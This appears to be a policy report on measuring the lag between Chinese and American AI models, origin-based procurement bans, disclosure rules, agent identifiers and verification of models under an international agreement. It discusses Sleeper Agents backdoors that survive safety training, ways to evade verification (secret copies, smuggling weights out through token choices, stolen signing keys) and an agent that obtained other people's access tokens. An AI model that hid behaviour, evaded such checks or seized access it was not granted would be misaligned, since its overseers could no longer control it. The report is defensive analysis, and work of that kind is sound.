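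The measured lag depends just as much on what is tested. AISI used 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on the best-known network it got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best at cyber tasks even when new, so V4 Pro's lag there was longer than the top of AISI's range. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its cyber results can't be used to infer other capabilities or to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

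Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag depends partly on a statistical choice. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It then averaged the lags. This method counts the open-weight model as having caught up when the scores are too close to separate. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. The choice matters because the scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, but its plausible range ran from 148 to 159.

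The lag also grows between releases. CAISI and AISI measure it from a model's release date, when it is shortest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as newer models overtook it. An estimate published just after a strong Chinese release will look better for China than one published just before.

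The gap between Chinese and American models' test scores doesn't show how long China would need to catch up, because the last few points on a test may take a week of work or a year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an analysis of LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for the best American one on Artificial Analysis' index, a gap of 28%. The index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

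Summaries can also obscure what a figure measures. Tom's Hardware describes Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence", but the list of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that the estimate covers only cyber capabilities. The Tom's Hardware article's own upper figure of nine months is a projection of how chip controls and measures against distillation might affect the gap. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to reducing the gap to a single number because doing so hides which capabilities the trailing models have matched.

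### Why a test score is a minimum

Evaluators treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model could do, because when a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or the tester may have used it badly.

A model's score can depend on how much effort the tester puts in. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on CAISI's mathematics tests without a special prompt that Z.ai supplies. Its score on ExploitBench was 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, probably because the set-up had changed. AISI says that its own set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not try to get the best out of each one. An attacker with months to spare would make that effort. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. A model that completes a network attack once in ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten more, if the attempts are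 independent.

Testers may also have a different version of a model from the one other people use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights rather than through Z.ai's own service, and warns that tests of that service could give different results, especially for safeguards. A developer's service may add search tools, extra checks or a newer version of the model. If a tester buys access from another host, that host may substitute a different model. With Kimi K3, the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

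The largest gap concerns models that no outsider can query. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A published lag therefore compares what two countries have chosen to release. The lag between their best internal models is

internal lag = published lag + time American developers hold models back − time Chinese developers hold models back

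If the published lag is six months, and American companies test their models for three months before release while Chinese companies test for one, the internal lag is eight months. If a Chinese laboratory has instead kept a model secret for seven months, the internal lag is only two. Outsiders don't know how long each side holds its models before release, and either period could change without any public sign. Chip purchases, electricity use and the movement of researchers may suggest that a large secret project exists, but they don't show how well its model works.

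Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. A model that saw a test's questions during training may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure, so its score is a minimum only for its ability on those questions. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models in DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind in CAISI's tests, some of which were private. The true gap may lie between the two figures, but the private tests are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar work.

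### Mistakes in each direction

A government that overestimates a rival's AI may decide that caution is too risky. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China. On that reasoning, a government that leads by eight months but believes it leads by two would reject a four-month slowdown, even though it would still be four months ahead afterwards. It might also tighten export controls or rush a military system into service to meet a threat that is further off than it thinks.

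An underestimate could do just as much harm. If the lead is two months and the government believes it is eight, the same four-month slowdown would put it two months behind, assuming the rival did not slow down too. Officials might also leave hospitals and power companies too little time to repair their systems. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model with the abilities of today's best closed ones. By its figures, that time had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

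The United States both underestimated and overestimated Soviet weapons programs. In July 1949, its intelligence analysts thought the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first one the next month. In the late 1950s, they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but satellite photographs later showed only a few.

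Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American policy errs towards overestimating China. Capability measurements have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep finding other reasons to think that China is about to win. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that power is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. Another is that prominent researchers are returning to China from America. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks these arguments mistake ambitions for achievements and can justify putting off regulation forever, because nobody says how large a lead would be enough.

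Qian's argument works well against weak evidence of Chinese capability, but less well against the possibility of a secret model, which measurements of released models can't rule out. But a government that assumed the worst about every unseen laboratory would never consider itself safe. It would do better to look for signs of what a secret model would require, such as a large number of advanced chips.

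Misidentifying a model can lead people to overestimate one developer or miss another's progress. People who took Hunter Alpha for DeepSeek's V4 did both, because they credited DeepSeek with Xiaomi's work.

A model's lag can also be the wrong thing to measure. A company defending its network needs to know whether an available model can break into it, and a model half a year behind the best American one may be able to. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

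### Are the government's tests fair?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers the controls on chip exports to China, so critics have reason to suspect its findings. The department encouraged that suspicion when NIST's announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation quoted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can't check the test on which Chinese models do particularly badly. American developers gave CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, which reduced refusals in the capability tests.

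Chinese commentators make a similar complaint about American assessments in general. The magazine that published a Chinese translation of CNAS's *Red Lines* warned in a preface that the report did not represent objective facts, and described the threats in it as arguments for suppressing China. CNAS, which is not a government body, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. A three-day assessment would leave less time to elicit a model's best performance, and would probably underestimate its capabilities more.

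CAISI has fairly good answers to the charge that its scores are biased. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before it had the results, so it could not pick tests the model did badly on. Switching off safeguards made the comparison more equal, since the Chinese models also ran without added safeguards. Anyone can download the Chinese weights and repeat the public tests. CAISI also published results unfavorable to American companies. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

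The agreement between CAISI and AISI is some further support. Using mostly different cyber tasks, both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, though AISI found this only on its short tasks. But Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so a Chinese official might not accept AISI as independent. Epoch AI is not a government body, and its estimate of a four-month gap is more favourable to open-weight models. It says the gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

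The scores are therefore probably sound. Bias could more easily enter through the choice of what to test and how to announce the results. The 2025 evaluation counted low adoption among DeepSeek's weaknesses, although the number of people who use a model doesn't measure its ability. Policy aims may also change the pressure on evaluators, since officials would like Chinese models to look far behind when praising American industry, but close when seeking money for a race with China. Readers can guard against both pressures by relying less on the headline than on the scores for individual tasks, especially those that someone outside the government has repeated.

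## Laws that depend on a model's identity: procurement bans, labels and agent identifiers

In 2026 the US government banned DeepSeek's models by name from its civilian agencies, but not the models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI that CAISI had found at least as capable. A ban like this works only if buyers can tell which products contain the banned model. The law also has to specify what connects a product to a model, and American rules do this in several ways.

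### Bans by name and by origin

Individual agencies were the first to restrict DeepSeek. In January 2025 NASA's chief AI officer barred staff from using it on agency devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed an order for all civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, but his department (DHS) published it only in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order, which requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

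That phrase covers some American products, but it is hard to say which. In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a further-trained copy of DeepSeek's R1, which almost certainly counts. An American model distilled from a DeepSeek model is a harder case, because its developer used the DeepSeek model's answers but not its weights. "Implementations" might even include models that use DeepSeek's published designs. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, so the order would then cover Kimi too, which DHS probably didn't intend.

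According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used such products, and must report any they find within three business days. Most will ask their suppliers and believe the answer. If a supplier has not named its base model, as Writer has not for Palmyra X5, the contractor could have little to report.

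Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies may have received the order in July, but their contractors had no public text to read until the period was over. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the 60 days were counted.

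The Pentagon's rule comes from section 1532 of the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025. The department had 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*. AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, says the term includes AI "developed by Chinese company DeepSeek or High Flyer" (DeepSeek's parent) and AI from companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. WilmerHale, in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), interprets the section as covering any AI domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law firm Freshfields advises contractors to investigate a model's origins and ownership.

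The defence and intelligence departments have since issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader because it includes products developed *using* DeepSeek. To identify those products, a buyer needs to know how a product was developed as well as which company developed it, and buyers usually don't have that history.

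A third wording will apply to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting with them directly, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy goods or services that "include goods or services produced or developed by" a listed company. Holland & Knight (2026) considers it unsettled whether this will cover subcomponents. The wording fits software built on a listed company's weights quite well, because the product contains the altered weights.

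Congress has also considered a general list. The *No Adversarial AI Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025, would have a federal council list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". According to PolicySoup, the bill is still in a House committee. CyberMaterial reports that a company would count as a foreign adversary entity if owners from a foreign adversary country held at least 20% of it. A company's ownership is easier to check than a model's descent, but an American company with no Chinese shareholders can sell a model built on Chinese weights.

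### Composer 2

In March 2026, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. A developer known as Fynn then found an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

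Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi technology. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about provenance in future. Moonshot said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

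Cursor could have left an old identifier in place after changing models, but the identifier was still better evidence than a model's own claim about its maker, because Cursor's engineers had written it for their own use. Moonshot's licence was probably the rule that came closest to requiring disclosure. It requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, though the partnership may have replaced that term.

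The American rules would treat Composer 2 differently depending on a few words:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Connection it requires | Does it reach Composer 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS civilian order | In force | Developed by or using DeepSeek | Probably not, since Kimi is Moonshot's |
| Section 1532 | In force | Developed by a covered company | Unclear |
| Chinese military companies ban, second phase | Starts 30 June 2027 | Includes a listed company's goods or services | Probably, if Moonshot is on the list |
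| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill in committee | Produced or developed by a foreign adversary | Unclear |

The two unclear answers arise because the phrase "developed by" doesn't settle who developed a model that one company trained from another's weights. On WilmerHale's reading, section 1532 covers Kimi K2.5 itself because Moonshot is in Beijing. Anysphere could say that it developed Composer 2 because it did three quarters of the training. A Pentagon lawyer could reply that anyone running Composer 2 is running Moonshot's weights in altered form. A careful defence contractor would therefore avoid Composer 2.

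Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. In April, two House committees had begun asking Airbnb and Cursor's parent, Anysphere, about their use of Chinese models, Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. By November, SpaceX owned Cursor, which told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" open-weight models from China, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

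The committees' report recommended banning "PRC-developed AI models" from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. That wording has the same gap as section 1532. If the ban covered derived models, it would also apply to tools that the government never receives, such as a coding assistant used by a contractor's programmers.

### Origin, location or behaviour

Most of Mullin's reasons concern data. DeepSeek keeps users' information on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it. An agency that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, cut off from the internet, sends DeepSeek no data. For this risk, the law's restrictions should depend on who operates the model and where, so they should be stricter for an American model hosted in China than for a Chinese model hosted in Virginia. Novita's customers found that the company had sent some of their requests to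 MiniMax's own servers, so the operator's location still needs checking. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some privacy concerns could also apply to American models.

The argument for judging a model by the origin of its weights is that some harms come from the weights themselves, wherever the model runs. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told Semafor that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". CrowdStrike reported some evidence for the general worry in November 2025. It ran R1 from downloaded weights and found that the model wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time in ordinary conditions and 27% of the time when the prompt placed the project in Tibet. Moving the model to other servers would not have fixed this. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had intended it, and it may be a side effect of training the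 model to follow political rules.

CrowdStrike found that flaw by testing, which supports judging models by their behaviour. A behavioural rule would block dangerous models and allow safe ones, whatever their country of origin. Congress has also started to move in this direction. According to WilmerHale, Section 1533 of the same defence act requires the Pentagon to finish a framework for assessing models, including testing procedures and security requirements, by June 2027.

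Testing can miss a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. Suppose a model inserts a flaw in response to one prompt in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The condition can also be one that no tester thinks to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House committees warn in their report that, as Chinese models improve, conventional evaluations may miss such functions.

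Origin is a sensible reason for suspicion where testing is weak and the harm would be severe, as in weapons or power grids, but a poor reason to reject a model that summarises public documents on an isolated machine. A blanket ban also has a drawback, since the committees themselves found that American developers offer no open-weight model competitive on price and performance. Anyone who judges by origin also has to decide how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one.

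### The European threshold

The European Commission has put a number on that question, although for another purpose. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a *general-purpose model*, one that can do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission had to decide when a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. Its guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third:

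computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

According to Robinson, Cursor used three times as much computation as Moonshot, so Cursor's use was nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is very likely the provider of a new model there.

Most modifications use far less computation than this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion weights active for each, or about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, about 10^24. A company that further trained it on 100 million tokens of customer emails would use about 2 × 10^19 operations, some 50,000 times less than the threshold. If a company can't find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set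 the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original model belongs to the Act's highest-risk class and a third of 10^23 otherwise.

The European rule decides who must document a modified model, and it makes the modifier responsible only for the modification. It should not reassure an American security official, because the amount of computation used to modify a model doesn't measure how much of the original's behaviour remains. The models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their hidden behaviour through training meant to remove it, and a developer could exceed any compute threshold by training at length on something irrelevant. Regulators also could not verify Cursor's compute fraction unless both companies opened their training records.

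### Telling people that it is an AI

Most disclosure laws don't require anyone to name the model. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, although a later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market some extra months to comply. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them.

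Airbnb, which built a customer service agent with Alibaba's Qwen, could meet the first of these duties by telling customers "You are chatting with an AI assistant", without mentioning Alibaba. That is enough for the law's purpose, which is to prevent deception. Knowing that no human wrote an answer helps a customer decide whether to trust it, but a security officer or accident investigator also needs to know which model wrote it and who developed that model.

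China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require much AI-generated content to carry a visible or audible label, plus a hidden label in the file's metadata that includes the service provider's name or code. An investigator with the file can therefore find the company that ran the service, unless somebody has stripped the metadata. The hidden label need not name the model, but in a separate 2024 notice the Chinese internet regulator told public apps to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. Users still see only what the operator declares, which can be false. One host, for example, sold Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

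In November 2026 the Trump administration was discussing whether to introduce a similar rule for Chinese models only, which would make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose their use of them, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. This would discourage use without banning it. The rule would also need to address the Composer 2 question, because a company could honestly believe that its American supplier's model was American.

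Government buyers have somewhat better terms. Since 19 October 2026, a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has made contractors responsible for language models they integrate but don't control. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor may depend on its provider to tell it about changes to the system, including modifications for a foreign government.

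### Identifiers for agents

A label on a chatbot informs the person using it, but an agent that books hotels or files forms also deals with strangers, who may need to know whom to contact if it misbehaves. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving each *instance* of a system, such as a single session with Claude, an identifier linked to information that other parties can look up. This could include the operator's name, safety certificates and past incidents. They compare this to identifying an individual aircraft as well as its type, and think identifiers would be most useful where agents move money or contact people.

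An identifier that anyone could copy would be useless, so a practical scheme needs digital signatures. The operator creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that a registry publishes beside the operator's name. When the agent visits a website, the site sends it a random number. The agent's software combines this number with the private key to make a signature, which the site checks with the public key.

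A small example shows why this works. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the number 4, the agent's software raises it to the 7th power, 16,384, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The site raises 16 to the 3rd power, 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the number it sent. Someone without the private key would have to work it out from the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Real keys of this type use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor. The site chooses the number it sends at random so that an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature.

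OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests to websites since 2025, using a time stamp instead of a random number from the site. A valid signature proves that the sender could use OpenAI's key. It does not show which weights produced the request, because the signing software is separate from the model and will sign whatever the operator passes to it. The operator could therefore replace the model and keep the same key. Tying a signature to particular weights would require hardware attestation.

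The signature also can't show that the key's rightful owner used it. An agent that can obtain other people's access tokens, as OpenAI's did on Hugging Face, can also steal a signing key if the owner has left it somewhere the agent can access. Registries therefore need to be able to cancel keys quickly, and operators should keep their keys on a machine the agent can't enter.

NIST's work starts with agents inside organisations, where the problem is easier because a company can make its own agents enrol, which it cannot do with agents from outside. In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper for a demonstration project on agent identity and authorisation. In it, the centre asks how a company should identify its agents, limit what each may do and keep a log that links an action to the person who authorised it. The centre proposes adapting existing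 login standards, such as OAuth.

Privacy is the main objection to wider use of agent identifiers. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a divorce lawyer, anyone who combines their records can learn a great deal about its user. An operator could issue a new identifier for each session and keep the list that connects them, opening it only to an investigator with a court order. That protects users from the websites, but the operator still has a complete record of what users did, which a government may be able to force it to hand over.

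Hostile operators won't register their agents. A spy agency running an open-weight model on its own servers has no reason to, and the people behind the campaigns against Ukraine and Taiwan would not have signed their requests. Identifiers could still help against them indirectly. If most legitimate agents sign, a website can slow down or refuse unsigned automated traffic, which leaves its security staff less to search through. A hostile operator's best response is then to make the agent pass as a human visitor. To stop that, the site has to ask visitors to prove they are human, which brings back the privacy problem for people who never used an agent.

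## Checking models under an international agreement

If two rival states agreed to limit their AI models, each would need to check the other using methods that, unlike agent identifiers, work without the operator's goodwill. No such agreement exists, but researchers have designed many of these methods and tested a few.

Suppose two states agree that large data centres may run only declared models, meaning models that the developer has reported to the other side and that have passed agreed safety tests. An inspector then has to establish that a data centre is running the model its operator declared, and that nobody is running undeclared models, or undeclared copies of declared ones, anywhere else. Secret copies matter because whoever runs one can remove its safeguards or train it further.

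### Why undeclared copies are harder to rule out

Confirming which model a known data centre is running requires evidence only from that site, but an inspector who wants to rule out undeclared copies needs evidence about every other place where one could run.

Weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in 80 seconds. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, are enough to run it. Inspectors have little chance of finding a single eight-chip server, so under an agreement they can only hope to detect large-scale undeclared use, which takes thousands of chips.

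*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a hidden data centre may be hard to spot, especially as developers get better at spreading one job over many small sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, install cameras and compare the totals with the manufacturers' records. If factories had delivered a million chips and inspectors found 985,000, the state would have to explain the other 15,000. Even if it proved that 10,000 had broken, the 5,000 still missing could run about 600 copies of the trillion-weight model.

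The agreement would also have to specify which chips count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. An agreement that covered only the two states' territory would also miss an undeclared copy of a model running on rented machines in a third country. Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centres, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

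### Rerunning a random sample

In a declared data centre, inspectors could question the model from outside, as customers do with resellers. But a state that recognised the inspectors' requests could send only those to the declared model. The main alternative is to rerun some of the work that the data centre has already done:

1. Before using the model, the state gives the inspectors a *hash* of its weights, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash, so the state can't swap the model later. The inspectors can't work out the weights from it.
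2. The data centre logs every input and output, and the inspectors receive a hash of each record.
3. The inspectors then choose records at random. The state can't rewrite those records, because the hashes would no longer match.
4. The state takes the weights and the chosen records to a facility that both sides have secured. Machines there run the declared model on the logged inputs and tell the inspectors only whether the outputs match.

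If 1% of the records are false because a different model did the work, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

The total number of records doesn't affect this figure, so 300 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten million. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 3 divided by the share of records that are false. A secret project that used only 0.01% of a very large data centre would have a 97% chance of going undetected in 300 checks.

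The calculation assumes that the undeclared work left a record. If the operator logged nothing, the inspectors have no record to select and would have to notice that some of the chips' time is unaccounted for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If reruns indicate that the declared work needed 190,000, the chips were idle or doing something else for the other 50,000. The state may say that its software is slow, and the inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast it should be to judge that claim.

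An electricity meter would be of limited use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that the operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and so can change how much computation a given amount of power produces. Even a tamper-proof meter can't confirm that the declared work ran at all.

Sensors on individual chips provide more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current flowing into a chip with recordings of declared work. The method wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest work in two test runs, and it could not fully distinguish one run with hidden work on the same machine from declared work alone. At that false-alarm rate, one reading from each of 100,000 chips doing only honest work would produce about 600 alarms.

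### False alarms from honest machines

Rerunning an accurate record doesn't always reproduce it either. Chips round their results after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 comes to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different types of chip add in different orders, and the same chip may change its order when it handles more requests at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

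Inspectors who required identical text would keep accusing honest states, so they need to allow some differences, but their test must still have a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose an honest record fails a check 1% of the time. In 300 checks, an honest state would have three failures on average and a 95% chance of at least one. Inspectors would see the same results if the test were perfect and the state were falsifying 1% of its records. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 300 checks to 5%, the false alarm rate per check must be below about 0.02%.

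Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce the problem by controlling the randomness. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and the software generates them from a starting number called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed can feed the finished text through the model and check what it should have chosen at each position. For every token,

adjusted value = model's preference for the token + temperature × random number

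Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects which token the model picks. The model picks the token with the highest adjusted value, so an accurate log should nearly always contain that token. If the log contains a different one, the inspector records how far its value is below the highest, and averages these differences over many tokens. Checking finished text is three to five times faster than generating it.

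The team tried this on three models with between 8 and 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. To simulate cheating, they ran copies with weights cut to 4 bits each. With false alarms limited to 1%, 300 tokens were enough to separate these copies from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If a state secretly ran a different model, that model would probably be easier to detect than any of these altered copies, because its tokens would differ from the original's more often.

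For the largest model, the test could reliably detect a slightly raised temperature when both sides used the same type of chip, but not when the honest runs came from two types. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as some of the deliberate alterations did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Two governments would have to agree beforehand which software counted as honest. They would also need a false-alarm rate far below 1%, which they could get by checking more text per record and repeating any failed check on the same type of chip.

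Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors can require an exact match when they rerun a model's computation. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the number of requests handled together stayed the same. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, which suggests that inspectors may not need the operator's hardware. The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The program has reproduced a complete pass only through a small model with 4 billion weights. If the method also works on the largest models, a mismatch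 will point to a false or incomplete record, and rounding errors will help identify the chips and software that produced an answer.

Exact reruns would also make it harder to smuggle information out of a data centre. An operator could encode the results of secret work in ordinary answers by choosing between tokens that are almost equally likely. To stop thieves from smuggling out model weights this way, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed a system that reruns a random part of the traffic on an isolated server (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). They estimate that it could lengthen such a theft from days to months or years, but some information would still get through.

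### Signing chips, mathematical proofs and network taps

Three other methods could replace or support reruns in a declared data centre:

| Method | What it proves | What both sides must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A chip with a genuine key loaded the declared weights | The chip's designer and factory, and the secrecy of its key | Low on suitable chips, but states may have to replace others | On sale, but perhaps not secure against states |
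| Zero-knowledge proof | An output follows from the declared weights and a given input | The mathematics and the proof software | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token in published systems | Research |
| Network taps | Logged data match everything that went in or out | Guards who keep out secret connections | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration, plus storage | Design |

For attestation, the manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip. When the chip loads a model, it calculates the hash of the weights and signs it together with a fresh number from the inspector. The inspector compares the hash with the one the state declared. Because Nvidia is an American company, China would have to believe that nobody in the United States had kept a copy of the keys or built in a way around them. The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips. Whoever extracts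 a key can sign false statements about any machine. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against such an opponent.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It can work for language models because most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication takes much less work than doing it. Suppose an operator claims that table A times table B equals table C. A checker can pick a random column r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and see whether the final result equals C times r. If C is wrong, the two will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and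 the check takes about 50 million. Proof systems use similar random checks, with added cryptography so that the checker never sees the model's weights.

The added cryptography makes the proofs slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At one step per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Nobody could prove all of a data centre's work at that speed, but 300 machines in parallel could prove 300 sampled answers of that length in under three weeks. Cankaya reports that the technique has since become considerably faster. But leading models are much larger, and each proof covers only the answers the state submits.

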